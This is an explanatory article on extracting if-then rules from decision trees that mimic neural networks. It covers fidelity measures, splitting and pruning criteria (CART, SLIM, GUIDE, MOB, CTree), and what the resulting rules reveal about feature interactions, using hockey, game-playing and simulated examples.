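# Extracting if-then rules from trees that mimic neural networks, and what the rules show about feature interactions

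## What a mimic tree is and what its rules describe

A mimic tree is a decision tree that copies the outputs of another model, usually a neural network too complex to interpret directly. A person can write out each path from the top of the tree to the bottom as an if-then rule. People use these rules to find out which inputs affect the network's prediction, which of them act together, and whether they raise or lower it. Researchers have built such trees since the 1990s for networks that diagnose heart disease, estimate the value of shots in ice hockey, and play simple video games.

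A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and returns a prediction. It computes the prediction through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, transforms it and passes the result on. Training sets the weights. *Cracking the Black Box* (Sun, Davis and colleagues, 2020) uses a network that takes a description of a moment in an ice hockey match (time remaining, the puck's position and velocity, the score difference, the action a player has just taken, and a window of earlier events). The network returns the probabilities that the home team scores next, that the away team does, and that the game ends before either scores again. Each hidden layer has 1,000 units, so a million weights connect one fully connected layer to the next. Nobody can tell by looking at those weights how the value of a shot changes when the shooter moves closer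 to the net.

The network in this arrangement is the *teacher*. To copy it, one feeds it a large set of inputs, records the output for each, and trains a tree on the resulting pairs. The recorded outputs are *soft labels*. After any real shot the home team either scored next or it didn't, whereas the soft label for that shot is a number such as 0.52. Other names for the tree are surrogate, student and distilled tree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey, write the general task as choosing a readable model g that minimises

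L(g, h) + λR(g)

where h is the teacher, L measures how far g departs from it, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets the price of complexity. The true outcomes appear nowhere in this expression. A mimic tree is a model of the teacher, and it reflects hockey only so far as the teacher does.

### One number per leaf, or one equation

Take an invented teacher that estimates the chance that the home team scores next after one of its players shoots. It has two inputs: t, the minutes remaining, and d, the distance from the net in metres. An ordinary *regression tree* sorts the shots by a series of *splits*, each a test on one input, until every shot has landed in a leaf. The leaf holds a single number, the average soft label of the shots that landed there. A tree with three leaves might yield these rules:

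- If t < 5, predict 0.17.
- If t ≥ 5 and d < 15, predict 0.53.
- If t ≥ 5 and d ≥ 15, predict 0.36.

Each *rule* joins the conditions along one branch with "and" and ends with the tree's prediction for that branch. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for reasoning over decision trees, uses the same definition. Every shot satisfies exactly one rule. A rule's *coverage* is the share of cases that satisfy it. If one shot in twelve is taken in the last five minutes, the top rule covers about 8% of shots.

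A *model tree* has splits of the same sort, but each leaf holds a small model, most often a linear equation

ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

in which each input xᵢ has a weight wᵢ and b is a constant. For the invented teacher a single split might be enough:

- If t < 5, predict 0.04t − 0.002d + 0.10.
- If t ≥ 5, predict 0.002t − 0.01d + 0.55.

With 30 minutes left, this tree gives 0.59 for a shot from 2 metres and 0.47 for a shot from 14 metres. The regression tree gives 0.53 for both and would need more splits to assign them different values.

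Those further splits can make a tree very large. In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) used trees to copy networks that had learned to play simple games. On Mountain Car, where the player must get a car to the top of a hill, a regression tree grown by the standard CART algorithm had about 1,772 leaves. A model tree grown by the M5 algorithm had 240, and its typical error against the network was less than half as large. On Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, the regression tree matched the network slightly more closely than the M5 tree, but it had more than 55,000 leaves, compared with 155 for the M5 tree.

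A tree with fewer leaves isn't always easier to read. In *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007) show a diabetes tree with seven nodes next to a conventional one with 25. Each of the smaller tree's four leaves contains an equation, and one of these equations has six weighted inputs. Dancey and colleagues concede that the smaller tree's overall readability is a matter of taste.

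### Fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely the tree's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. Three measures are common. Here hₖ is the teacher's output on case k, gₖ is the tree's output on the same case, and h̄ is the teacher's average output over all n cases.

The root mean squared error gives the typical size of a miss, in the units of the prediction:

RMSE = √( Σ(gₖ − hₖ)² / n )

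Sun and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.012 for their closest tree on the value of hockey shots, which is a probability. Giving every shot the average value produces an RMSE of 0.139.

R² compares the squared misses with the spread of the teacher's own outputs:

R² = 1 − Σ(gₖ − hₖ)² / Σ(hₖ − h̄)²

R² is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a constant guess at the average. The two hockey figures give an R² of about 0.99. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) uses R² in this sense, with the black box's predictions in place of the usual observed data.

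When the teacher outputs a class, such as "ill" or "healthy", fidelity is the share of cases in which the tree and the teacher agree (gₖ = hₖ).

The same tree can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the invented teacher outputs 0.59 for the shot from 2 metres and 0.47 for the shot from 14 metres. The regression tree predicts 0.53 for both, missing each by 0.06, so its RMSE is 0.06, which looks small. Its R² on this pair is zero because it captures none of the difference between them. If outputs above 0.5 count as "yes" and those below as "no", the tree agrees with the teacher on one shot out of two.

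Fidelity also depends on the set of inputs over which it is measured. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) computes R² only in the neighbourhood of a single case, for small surrogates meant to explain that one prediction. Even there, the fidelity of an ordinary tree levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers. *ReasonX* measures fidelity at a single leaf, as the estimated probability that the teacher gives the same output as the tree. Vidal and Ferry note that most surrogates in use match their teacher only on a finite sample, with no guarantee elsewhere.

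### Main effects and interactions

The *main effect* of an input is the part of its influence that stays the same whatever the other inputs are. Two inputs *interact* when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. As a formula, a function g has no interaction between x₁ and x₂ if it is possible to write

g(x) = g₁(all inputs except x₂) + g₂(all inputs except x₁)

This matches the definition in words. If x₁ changes while everything else is held fixed, g₂ does not change because it doesn't contain x₁, and g₁ changes by an amount that cannot depend on x₂. The test applies to both networks and trees.

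One of the artificial functions in Herbinger and colleagues' simulations makes a convenient example:

x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃

Here x₁ doesn't interact with the other features, because it appears in a term of its own. Raising x₂ by one unit changes the result by 4 + 3x₃, which is 1 when x₃ is −1 and 7 when x₃ is 1. The terms can't be regrouped to separate x₂ from x₃, so these two features interact.

The invented model tree also contains an interaction, although neither of its equations multiplies t by d. Moving the shot ten metres further out lowers the prediction by 0.10 with thirty minutes left, but by only 0.02 with three minutes left. Subtracting the late effect from the early one gives −0.08, the *difference of differences*. A value of zero would mean that time and distance do not interact across the values compared. Within each leaf the effects of the inputs add up, so the interaction comes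 from the split on time, which switches from one equation to the other.

Herbinger and colleagues designed their trees so that, ideally, the splits handle the interactions and the leaves contain only main effects. This works less well for a smooth product like 3x₂x₃, where the effect of x₂ changes continuously with x₃. Trees that mimicked a linear model with a short formula containing this product reached an R² of 0.96 on held-out data with about two leaves, but needed about 16 leaves to reach 0.999.

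### Querying the network or reading its weights

One of the two main ways to get rules out of a network is to read the weights of each unit. Dancey and colleagues call such methods decompositional and give the example of a unit that switches on when at least three of the four conditions a, b, c and not-d hold. From the weights, one can list the combinations that switch it on, such as "if a and b and c" or "if a and b and not-d". But the number of such rules grows exponentially with the number of units, and this way of listing them requires units that are either on or off, which the units in most networks are not.

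Mimic trees belong to the methods that the same paper calls pedagogical, which ignore the network's weights and only record its outputs for given inputs. Hybrids that also use the weights are called "eclectic". Much like the older literature, *From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, describes a trade-off in which reading the weights gives highly faithful rules but takes heavy computation, while querying scales better and works with any architecture.

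Because a mimic tree is fitted to a network's outputs, its rules describe only which outputs go with which inputs, not the steps in between. Two networks with different weights but identical outputs would produce the same tree from the same queries.

A mimic tree only approximates the network, even when the rules taken from it match the tree exactly. Alsowail and colleagues used a CART tree to mimic a network that classifies breast tumours, then turned the tree's branches into 14 rules. The rules preserve every condition and class label in the tree, but the researchers warn against reading them as an exact representation of the network.

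### From TREPAN to linear model trees

Craven and Shavlik set the pattern for mimic trees in the mid-1990s with TREPAN, a program they presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, which means it can have the network classify any input. Ordinary tree-growing programs have very few cases left for the lowest splits, because each split divides the remaining cases. TREPAN generates new cases that satisfy all the conditions on the branch so far and has the network classify them, so it considers at least 1,000 cases before every split. Its splits can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes to keep them readable.

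The experiments covered four problems and compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that grows trees from the raw data. All figures are percentages on held-out cases.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
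| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

Accuracy here means how often the tree gives the correct answer, and fidelity means how often it gives the same answer as the network. On heart disease, the tree matched the network for 94% of patients and was correct for 82%.

Dancey and colleagues replaced the class labels in TREPAN's leaves with logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. On 12 benchmark data sets, their trees were more accurate than both C4.5 trees and an earlier kind of extracted tree. Fidelity also rose on most of them, though on two small data sets a tree grown directly from the data agreed with the network more often than the extracted tree did. The extracted trees were still trained on the network's classes, not its numerical outputs.

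Other researchers later trained simple models, including decision trees, on the soft labels of deep networks. Liu and colleagues point out that this work covered only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. In 2018 they extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. The network in this case estimates the future reward expected from an action in a given situation, so its output is continuous. Liu and colleagues mimicked such networks with trees that have linear equations in the leaves. In 2020, two of them and other researchers applied the approach to hockey and soccer, using data sets of more than seven million events.

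### Why copy a network instead of growing a tree on the data

One reason to train a mimic tree on the network's outputs is that the goal is to explain the network. A tree trained on the raw data may learn different patterns from the ones the network uses, in which case its rules would describe the data without explaining the network.

Another reason is accuracy. In the table above, the trees copied from networks beat the C4.5 trees on all four problems, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The network learned from the same data, but it can also label inputs that nobody observed, which partly explains the advantage. Sun and colleagues took recorded sequences of play that ended in, say, a pass, replaced the pass with a shot, and used the network to estimate the value of that shot. Professionals rarely shoot from far out, so match data contain few examples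 of bad long shots. The added cases mean the tree can learn how much distance matters.

The comparison is rougher for the games. Liu and colleagues also tested a tree that learned directly from play, without a network to copy. On Cart Pole it scored 21, while their linear mimic tree scored at least 146 and the network scored 176. It also did worse than the linear mimic tree in the other two games. Some of that gap is probably due to the leaves, because the directly learned tree had only one value in each. CART mimic trees also have one value per leaf, but they still did far better than the direct tree on Cart Pole (101) and clearly better on Mountain Car. On Flappy Bird, played from raw images, CART mimic trees scored about the same as the direct tree (79.1 against 78.5), and one-value trees grown by M5 did much worse (42). So copying a network usually helped in these experiments, but how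 much it helped depended heavily on the kind of tree.

A mimic tree reproduces the network's mistakes along with its strengths, so a rule about long shots that is faithful to the network is sound as a rule about hockey only if the network judged long shots correctly.

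## How the tree is grown, and what a split then means

To grow a mimic tree, one collects inputs, has the teacher label them, and repeatedly divides the cases using the split that scores best on some criterion. Under the most common criterion, a split shows only that the teacher's average output differs a lot between the two sides. Under other criteria, it shows that a single linear equation fitted the teacher badly. Two rules with the same wording can therefore be very different evidence about interactions, depending on the criterion used to grow the tree.

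### Choosing the training inputs

The obvious choice is to train the tree on the inputs the teacher learned from, replacing each recorded outcome with the teacher's soft label. For a network that learned a game by playing it, these inputs come from a log of the situations it met and the actions it took during training. Liu and colleagues call this approach experience training and point out that the log is large, that people who have only the finished network may not have it, and that much of it consists of bad moves from before the network learned to play.

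In an alternative they call active play, they let the finished network play and recorded what happened. The program starts by choosing actions at random and gradually shifts to the actions the network rates highest, so the cases include some situations a good player would avoid. The network supplies a soft label at every step.

The choice of inputs matters because a tree can match the network closely across the log and still play badly. On Mountain Car, where scores closer to zero are better, the network scored −126. The M5 model tree had a typical error of 0.24 against the network and scored −179, while the linear mimic tree that Liu and colleagues designed had a larger error, 0.94, but scored −155. They attribute this to M5 fitting the whole log equally, including early blunders, while their own tree learns in small batches and ends up fitting the most recent, better-played cases more closely.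 When they trained their tree by active play, its score rose slightly in all three games, and it had fewer leaves each time.

A tree that plays on its own can also reach situations the teacher never does, and it has no training cases for them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this with DAgger, which repeatedly collects situations from play by both the teacher and the current tree and adds them to the training set.

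For hockey and soccer, Sun and colleagues had millions of recorded events but couldn't let the network play. They used the substituted shots described in the previous section, a technique they call *action replacement*. For a target action A′, they randomly picked a recorded situation S in which the player had taken a different action, and used the network's estimate Q(S, A′) as the soft label.

The labels for these added cases are the network's guesses about situations with few real examples. Sun and colleagues defend them by noting that a trained network's output amounts to a weighted average of the labels of nearby training cases. This defense is weaker for a shot from a team's own end of the rink, because there are hardly any nearby shots to average.

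### Splitting to reduce variance

CART uses the standard criterion for regression trees, and both Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues adopted it for their mimic trees. At each node, it picks the split that leaves the soft labels on each side as similar to one another as possible. If a node holds N cases and a split sends N₁ of them to one side and N₂ to the other, the score of the split is

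reduction = Var(all N) − [ (N₁/N) · Var(side 1) + (N₂/N) · Var(side 2) ]

where Var is the variance of the soft labels.

Sun and colleagues start with all the cases at the top of the tree. For each input, they find a promising threshold and compute how much splitting there would reduce the variance. They split on the input with the largest reduction, then repeat the process on each side. A node stays a leaf if no split reduces the variance or if every split would leave fewer than 100 cases on one side.

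A little algebra turns the score into a simpler form:

reduction = (N₁/N) · (N₂/N) · (mean of side 1 − mean of side 2)²

So the criterion depends only on how far apart the two average outputs are and how evenly the split divides the cases. It does not measure whether the effect of one input depends on another input.

Under this formula, the choice of split also depends on the training inputs. Suppose the teacher's outputs for long-range shots average 0.3 lower than for other shots. If 5% of the training cases are long-range shots, separating them reduces the variance by 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.09, or about 0.004. If action replacement raises their share to 50%, the reduction is 0.0225, more than five times as large. Distance could then become the top split even though the teacher hasn't changed.

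Suppose the teacher is x₁ + 4x₂, which has no interactions, and both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Splitting at x₂ = 0 gives average outputs of −2 and 2 and reduces the variance by 4, from a total of 5.67, so the criterion strongly favors this split. But if the leaves contain linear equations, both sides end up with the same one, x₁ + 4x₂, and the split is pointless. The criterion was designed for trees with constant leaves, where the split would be useful because the tree has no other way to represent the effect of x₂.

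It can also miss a real interaction. In the function from the previous section, x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, with x₃ spread over the same range, the effect of x₂ depends heavily on x₃. But the average output is zero for both low and high x₃, because positive and negative values of x₂ cancel out, so a split on x₃ at the top of the tree scores zero. The tree splits on x₂ at 0, then on x₂ again within each half, before a split on x₃ scores best anywhere.

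Sun and colleagues grew their hockey and soccer trees with this criterion, so a rule from those trees that includes both time and distance doesn't by itself show that the two interact.

Liu and colleagues split a leaf only when further training of its linear equation has stopped improving the fit enough. They then choose where to split it by variance reduction. A split therefore suggests that the equation fitted badly, though the input used for the split need not be the reason. They also tried choosing the split that most improved the linear fit, but dropped that option, citing earlier work in which it made the final trees harder to understand.

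The threshold in a rule depends partly on a computational shortcut, because testing every observed value of an input is slow when there are a million of them. Sun and colleagues tried several faster methods on the same data. One sorts the cases by the input and updates the variance on each side in a single pass. Another fits two joined line segments and puts the threshold at the joint. For the value of hockey shots, these two methods produced trees with typical errors of 0.012 and 0.014. Choosing the threshold by the largest t-statistic, or by fitting two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, gave errors of 0.057 and 0.055. The methods differed much less for the value of soccer shots.

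### What pruning removes

Trees grown by variance reduction tend to be too large, and pruning cuts them back. Sun and colleagues score each node by the error of a linear equation fitted to its cases, plus a charge for complexity:

E = Σ(y − w·x)² + λR(w)

Here y is the soft label, w·x is the equation's prediction, R(w) measures the complexity of the weights, and λ sets how strongly that complexity is penalised. For a node v with two leaves below it, v₁ and v₂, the procedure deletes the split and makes v a leaf if E(v) < E(v₁) + E(v₂). It then repeats the comparison further up the tree. Trees were smaller when R(w) counted the weights, and fidelity on held-out cases was better when R(w) penalised their size.

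When the teacher is x₁ + 4x₂, two sister leaves have the same equation, so one equation at their parent fits just as well with half as many weights. The procedure merges the leaves, then their parents, and eventually reduces the whole tree to a single equation.

It works less well when a pointless split has a useful one beneath it. Suppose the invented hockey teacher also adds 0.25 to its output whenever the home team has an extra skater, which happens on a quarter of the shots. The bonus is the same at any time and distance, so the extra skater interacts with nothing. By the formula above, splitting on it reduces the variance by 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.012. Splitting on time reduces the variance by at most 0.010, so the extra skater goes to the top of the tree, with a split on time below it on each side:

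- If no extra skater and t < 5, predict 0.04t − 0.002d + 0.10.
- If no extra skater and t ≥ 5, predict 0.002t − 0.01d + 0.55.
- If extra skater and t < 5, predict 0.04t − 0.002d + 0.35.
- If extra skater and t ≥ 5, predict 0.002t − 0.01d + 0.80.

Pruning keeps both splits on time, because each separates two different equations. It never tests the top split, because the nodes directly below that split aren't leaves. A tree with one split on time and a weight for the extra skater in each leaf would be exactly as accurate with half as many rules, but pruning can't produce it, because it can only delete splits from the bottom, not reorder them. All four rules mention the extra skater, so a reader could easily conclude that it changes how time or distance matters.

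One can also judge pruning by how well the pruned tree performs its task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) plots the number of leaves in pruned trees against the reward they earn. Pruning can't recover behaviour that the starting tree didn't capture, and the starting trees, limited to a size of 1,024, copied neural networks with mixed success. On a current version of Cart Pole, the starting tree scored 488 and the network 500, but on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the starting tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898.

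### Splitting where the leaf equation fits badly

Another family of methods fits the linear equation first, then looks for a split that corrects its errors. For x₁ + 4x₂, the equation at the top of the tree is already exact, so there is no reason to split.

For x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, the best single linear equation is x₁ + 4x₂. It leaves out 3x₂x₃, so its mean squared error is 1. Splitting at x₃ = 0 gives x₂ a weight of 2.5 on one side and 5.5 on the other, which reduces the error to 0.25. Splitting at x₂ = 0 does equally well, because x₃ then gets weights of −1.5 and 1.5. Splitting on x₁ doesn't help. This kind of criterion therefore immediately identifies the two interacting inputs, including x₃, which scored zero on variance reduction.

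SLIM (surrogate locally interpretable models) does this by exhaustive search. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed it specifically for copying other models, in *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*. For every input and every candidate threshold, SLIM fits one equation on each side, then chooses the split with the lowest total squared error. This takes a lot of computation and, like CART, favors inputs with many distinct values. Such an input offers more thresholds to try, so it is more likely than a yes-or-no input to produce the best split by luck.

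Three older algorithms avoid this bias by choosing the input before the threshold. Statisticians developed MOB (model-based recursive partitioning), CTree (conditional inference trees) and GUIDE (generalized, unbiased interaction detection and estimation) to model observed data, but the algorithms work equally well on soft labels. Each runs a statistical test on every input, chooses the one with the strongest result, and then looks for a threshold within that input only.

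The tests differ in what they compare with the input. The simplest choice is the *residual*, the equation's error on a case. In the example, the residual is 3x₂x₃, which averages zero at every value of x₃, so a plot of the residuals against x₃ would show no trend even though x₃ is one of the two interacting inputs.

MOB and CTree therefore use *scores*. Each case has one score for each weight in the equation, which measures how far that case alone would pull the weight up or down. In a linear equation, the score is proportional to the residual times that weight's input. With a residual of 3x₂x₃, the score for the weight of x₂ is 3x₂²x₃, which is negative when x₃ is low and positive when x₃ is high, so the weight of x₂ should change with x₃. MOB sorts the cases by a candidate input and checks whether the running total of the scores drifts further than expected by chance. For a numerical input,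 CTree checks whether the scores correlate with it.

GUIDE uses only the sign of each residual and tests whether positive and negative signs are unevenly spread over the range of an input. In this example, that test would miss the effect of x₃, since half the signs are positive at any value of x₃. But GUIDE also tests pairs of inputs, and every residual is positive when x₂ and x₃ are both high.

Schlosser, Hothorn and Zeileis (2019), in *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning*, show that the three algorithms build their tests from a common set of interchangeable parts. According to Herbinger and colleagues' summary of that paper, scores generally detect changes in the weights better than residuals do, CTree's test is better at detecting gradual changes, and MOB's is better at detecting abrupt ones.

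### Interactions and bends

A linear equation can also fit badly because the effect of a single input is curved. If the teacher contains the term 2x₂², a straight line fitted to it is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. A split on x₂ allows two lines, one falling and one rising, which fit much better. This improvement counts the same under the splitting criterion as one from separating an interaction, so a split where the leaf equation fits badly indicates either an interaction or a curved effect.

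Herbinger and colleagues measured how often bends were to blame. They had XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small trees, learn a function with two curved main effects and two interactions, and then copied it with SLIM. The function was

x₁ + 2x₂² + x₃ log|x₃| + x₄x₅ + x₁x₄ (the last term only when x₆ = 0)

so x₂ and x₃ are the inputs that don't interact with anything. Growth stopped at a node once the R² there passed 0.9.

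| Model in the leaves | Average number of leaves | Splits on inputs without interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 19.8 | 61% |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 3.6 | 39% |
| Spline (joined line segments) | 1.9 | 0% |
| Smooth curves (GAM) | 1.9 | 0% |

With linear leaves, most splits had nothing to do with interactions. Polynomial leaves lowered that share, but only splines and smooth curves brought it to zero, and they give the reader plotted curves instead of a formula.

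But the spline trees had only about one split each, and some had none. One split can't represent both interactions in the function, but the trees stopped growing once they reached the required R². Flexible leaves made the remaining splits more trustworthy as signs of interaction, while stopping early left other interactions out of the tree.

### The 2023 comparison

Herbinger and colleagues ran SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree with linear leaves on three artificial functions. In each of 100 repetitions, they drew 1,000 training cases and 500 test cases. Each tree had at most six levels and at least 50 cases per leaf. The teachers were an XGBoost model and a linear or additive model, not neural networks, and the researchers specified which inputs interact in each one.

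SLIM and GUIDE stopped splitting when the gain in fit fell below a threshold γ. MOB and CTree stopped when the test was no longer significant at level α. The table gives the results with XGBoost as the teacher and both γ and α set to 0.05.

| Function | Measure | SLIM | GUIDE | MOB | CTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth interaction | Leaves | 14.3 | 14.2 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| | Test R² | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
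| Categorical interaction | Leaves | 4.0 | 4.0 | 14.6 | 13.5 |
| | Test R² | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.956 |
| Both kinds | Leaves | 14.8 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| | Test R² | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.974 |

**The smooth interaction** is again x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃. All four algorithms copied it equally well, and all needed many leaves. The trees in the previous section with about two leaves (R² of 0.96) and about 16 leaves (R² of 0.999) copied the linear teacher. SLIM and GUIDE stopped at about two leaves with the strict setting of γ = 0.15, and all four algorithms grew about 16 with looser settings.

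These figures follow from the arithmetic above. The total variance is 6.67, so a mean squared error of 0.25 after one split gives an R² of 0.9625. Each further doubling of the number of leaves divides the remaining squared error by four, so 16 leaves give 0.9994. Splitting has no natural end, because no finite number of splits turns a smooth product into separate main effects. The trees probably stopped near 16 leaves because each leaf had to hold at least 50 cases. Dividing 1,000 cases evenly among 16 leaves puts about 62 in each, which is too few to split again. That would also explain why MOB averaged 15.78 leaves at all three significance levels with the linear teacher. The 16 rules from such a tree all describe parts of one interaction.

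**The categorical interaction** is

x₁ − 8x₂ + 16x₂ (only when x₃ = 0) + 8x₂ (only when x₁ is above its mean)

where x₃ is either 0 or 1. The weight of x₂ is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on x₃ and on whether x₁ is high. Four leaves are enough for an exact copy, provided the tree splits on x₃ and x₁. SLIM and GUIDE found these splits in every run with the XGBoost teacher when γ was 0.05 or 0.10. At 0.15 they stopped after one split, with an R² of 0.83.

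MOB made 86% of its splits on x₂ and CTree made 98% of them there, and both had more than three times as many leaves and a worse fit. A likely reason is that the effects of x₂ and x₃ depend on each other, so the tests flag both inputs, and on this function the signal is stronger for x₂. A split on x₂ correctly indicates an interaction, since x₂ takes part in both, but x₂ is a bad place to split. Splitting on x₃ separates the two groups completely, whereas splitting on x₂ only narrows the range over which a smooth relationship varies. SLIM and GUIDE choose between inputs by comparing the actual errors of the leaf equations (GUIDE does so for pairs of numerical inputs), which may be why they avoided this problem here.

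The four-leaf result also depended on the teacher. When the teacher was an additive model, at γ = 0.05 SLIM averaged 8.6 leaves and GUIDE 6.1, with as many as 16 in a single tree. At γ = 0.10, both averaged 2.6 leaves and an R² of only 0.89.

SLIM and GUIDE had a small advantage on the function with both kinds of interaction. They split on the yes-or-no inputs more often than MOB and CTree, although even SLIM made 91% of its splits on numerical inputs, compared with 97% for MOB and over 99% for CTree.

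Herbinger and colleagues also compared how consistently the algorithms divided the cases across repetitions. They used the Rand index, the share of all pairs of cases that both trees put in the same leaf or both trees put in different leaves. An index of 1 means the two trees divide the cases identically. They computed it only for trees with equal numbers of leaves, because the number of leaves affects the index. MOB and CTree were on average more consistent on the mixed function. On the smooth function with the XGBoost teacher, they were more consistent when the trees were small, but this advantage shrank as the trees grew. With the linear teacher on the same function, they had no such advantage.

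Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB or CTree when numerical inputs interact smoothly. For smooth interactions, they also suggest considering a non-tree model, such as one with an explicit term for each interacting pair. That advice seems right given the 16 leaves.

In a further test, the researchers added inputs that had no effect on the outcome. None of the trees that copied a linear model split on these inputs. When the researchers grew trees on the raw data instead, 7% of the SLIM trees split on them, and GUIDE trees did so most often. Soft labels from a good teacher contain much less random noise than real outcomes, so a tree is less likely to mistake noise for a pattern. But this was an easy case, because the teacher had the right formula from the start.

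### Later work with other teachers

It is uncertain how far these results apply to neural networks. *SAILS* (2026) presents a method for analysing the interactions a model has learned. In its simulations, XGBoost models never learned linear interactions, even when the true ones were linear, because a sum of small trees changes its output in steps. Additive models and support vector machines often did learn linear interactions. The shape of the interactions a tree has to copy therefore depends partly on the teacher. The hockey network's output changes continuously with its inputs, so leaf counts from the XGBoost runs may be a poor guide to trees that mimic it.

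*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), the largest follow-up, used another kind of teacher, random forests (averages of many trees). It compared 12 methods on 11 simulations and 67 benchmark data sets. SLIM came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 data sets with a numerical outcome. This is good evidence that SLIM's advantage isn't limited to made-up functions.

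GUIDE's results were very different from those in 2023. It often made no split, leaving one linear equation for all the cases, and such an equation can't contain an interaction. The settings may partly explain this, because every leaf had to hold at least 10% of the training cases and the researchers did not tune the settings to each data set. On 12 of the 28 data sets, both GUIDE and a plain linear model were among the three methods closest to the forest, which suggests that those forests were nearly linear anyway. The results for MOB and CTree aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Mairhöfer and colleagues gave these trees constant leaves.

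Mairhöfer and colleagues also checked whether each method used the same inputs as the forest. Methods that matched the forest's predictions well sometimes relied on different inputs, and the researchers warn against assuming that a surrogate's splits are the forest's own just because the predictions match.

### Splitting on interaction itself

Some newer criteria measure interaction directly, which avoids confusing it with bends. For each case, they use a curve showing how the teacher's output changes as one input varies and the case's other inputs stay fixed. Subtracting each curve's own average removes differences in height. If the input has no interactions, the centred curves are identical, however bent they are, so their spread around the mean curve measures interaction without being affected by curvature.

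For the term 2x₂², every case has the same centred curve, so the spread is zero. For 3x₂x₃, a case's line rises when x₃ = 1 and falls when x₃ = −1, so the spread is large. Splitting on x₃ separates the rising lines from the falling ones.

*GRANITE* (2026) describes two algorithms that choose splits to reduce this spread. REPID does it for one input at a time, and GADGET looks for a single set of regions that works for several inputs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses GADGET's measure but grows a separate tree for each input. In its example of predicting bicycle rentals, the tree for hour of the day splits on whether it is a working day, because commuters produce morning and evening peaks on those days. Humidity doesn't interact with any other input, so it keeps a single curve. If all inputs shared one tree, as in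 SLIM, the split on working days would apply to humidity too.

The method uses the black-box model only to find the regions and then fits its curves to the real outcomes, so the final product isn't a mimic tree. But the splitting step would work with any teacher you can query, including a neural network. Its main weakness is that drawing the curves combines values that may never occur together, such as a high temperature and a winter month. When inputs are strongly correlated, the spread can reflect how the teacher behaves on impossible cases, so the paper recommends computing the effects differently.

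## Turning branches into if-then rules

Turning a finished mimic tree into rules is mostly mechanical. Choosing which rules to show is harder, because a tree that copies a real network often has hundreds or thousands of leaves.

### The procedure

Suppose a small tree copies the invented hockey teacher from 1,200 shots. People usually rescale a network's inputs before training it, so suppose this one receives the minutes remaining as t′ = (t − 30)/20 and the distance in metres as d′ = (d − 15)/10. The tree has three splits and four leaves:

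- t′ < −1.25: leaf A
- t′ ≥ −1.25
  - d′ < 0
    - d′ < −0.9: leaf B
    - d′ ≥ −0.9: leaf C
  - d′ ≥ 0: leaf D

The rules come out in seven steps.

1. List the path to each leaf. The path to leaf C is t′ ≥ −1.25, then d′ < 0, then d′ ≥ −0.9.
2. Join the conditions on each path with "and".
3. Merge repeated tests on one input. For leaf C, the two tests on distance become the interval −0.9 ≤ d′ < 0. For leaf B, d′ < 0 and d′ < −0.9 reduce to d′ < −0.9, because any shot that passes the stricter test also passes the other.
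4. Convert the thresholds to real units. Here −1.25 × 20 + 30 gives 5 minutes. The two distance thresholds become 15 and 6 metres.
5. Attach the prediction, which is the leaf's average soft label or its equation.
6. Attach the rule's coverage and its own error against the teacher, if possible on cases that played no part in growing the tree.
7. Rank the rules and select the ones to show.

After six steps, the example looks like this:

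| Leaf | Rule | Coverage | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | If t < 5, predict 0.17 | 8% | 0.06 |
| B | If t ≥ 5 and d < 6, predict 0.58 | 17% | 0.04 |
| C | If t ≥ 5 and 6 ≤ d < 15, predict 0.51 | 42% | 0.04 |
| D | If t ≥ 5 and d ≥ 15, predict 0.36 | 33% | 0.09 |

In a model tree, the leaf equations also need converting to real units. For example, 0.04t′ − 0.10d′ + 0.46 becomes 0.002t − 0.01d + 0.55. The weight of distance is 2.5 times that of time in size in the rescaled equation, and five times in real units. Because the ratio depends on the units, it doesn't by itself show which input matters more.

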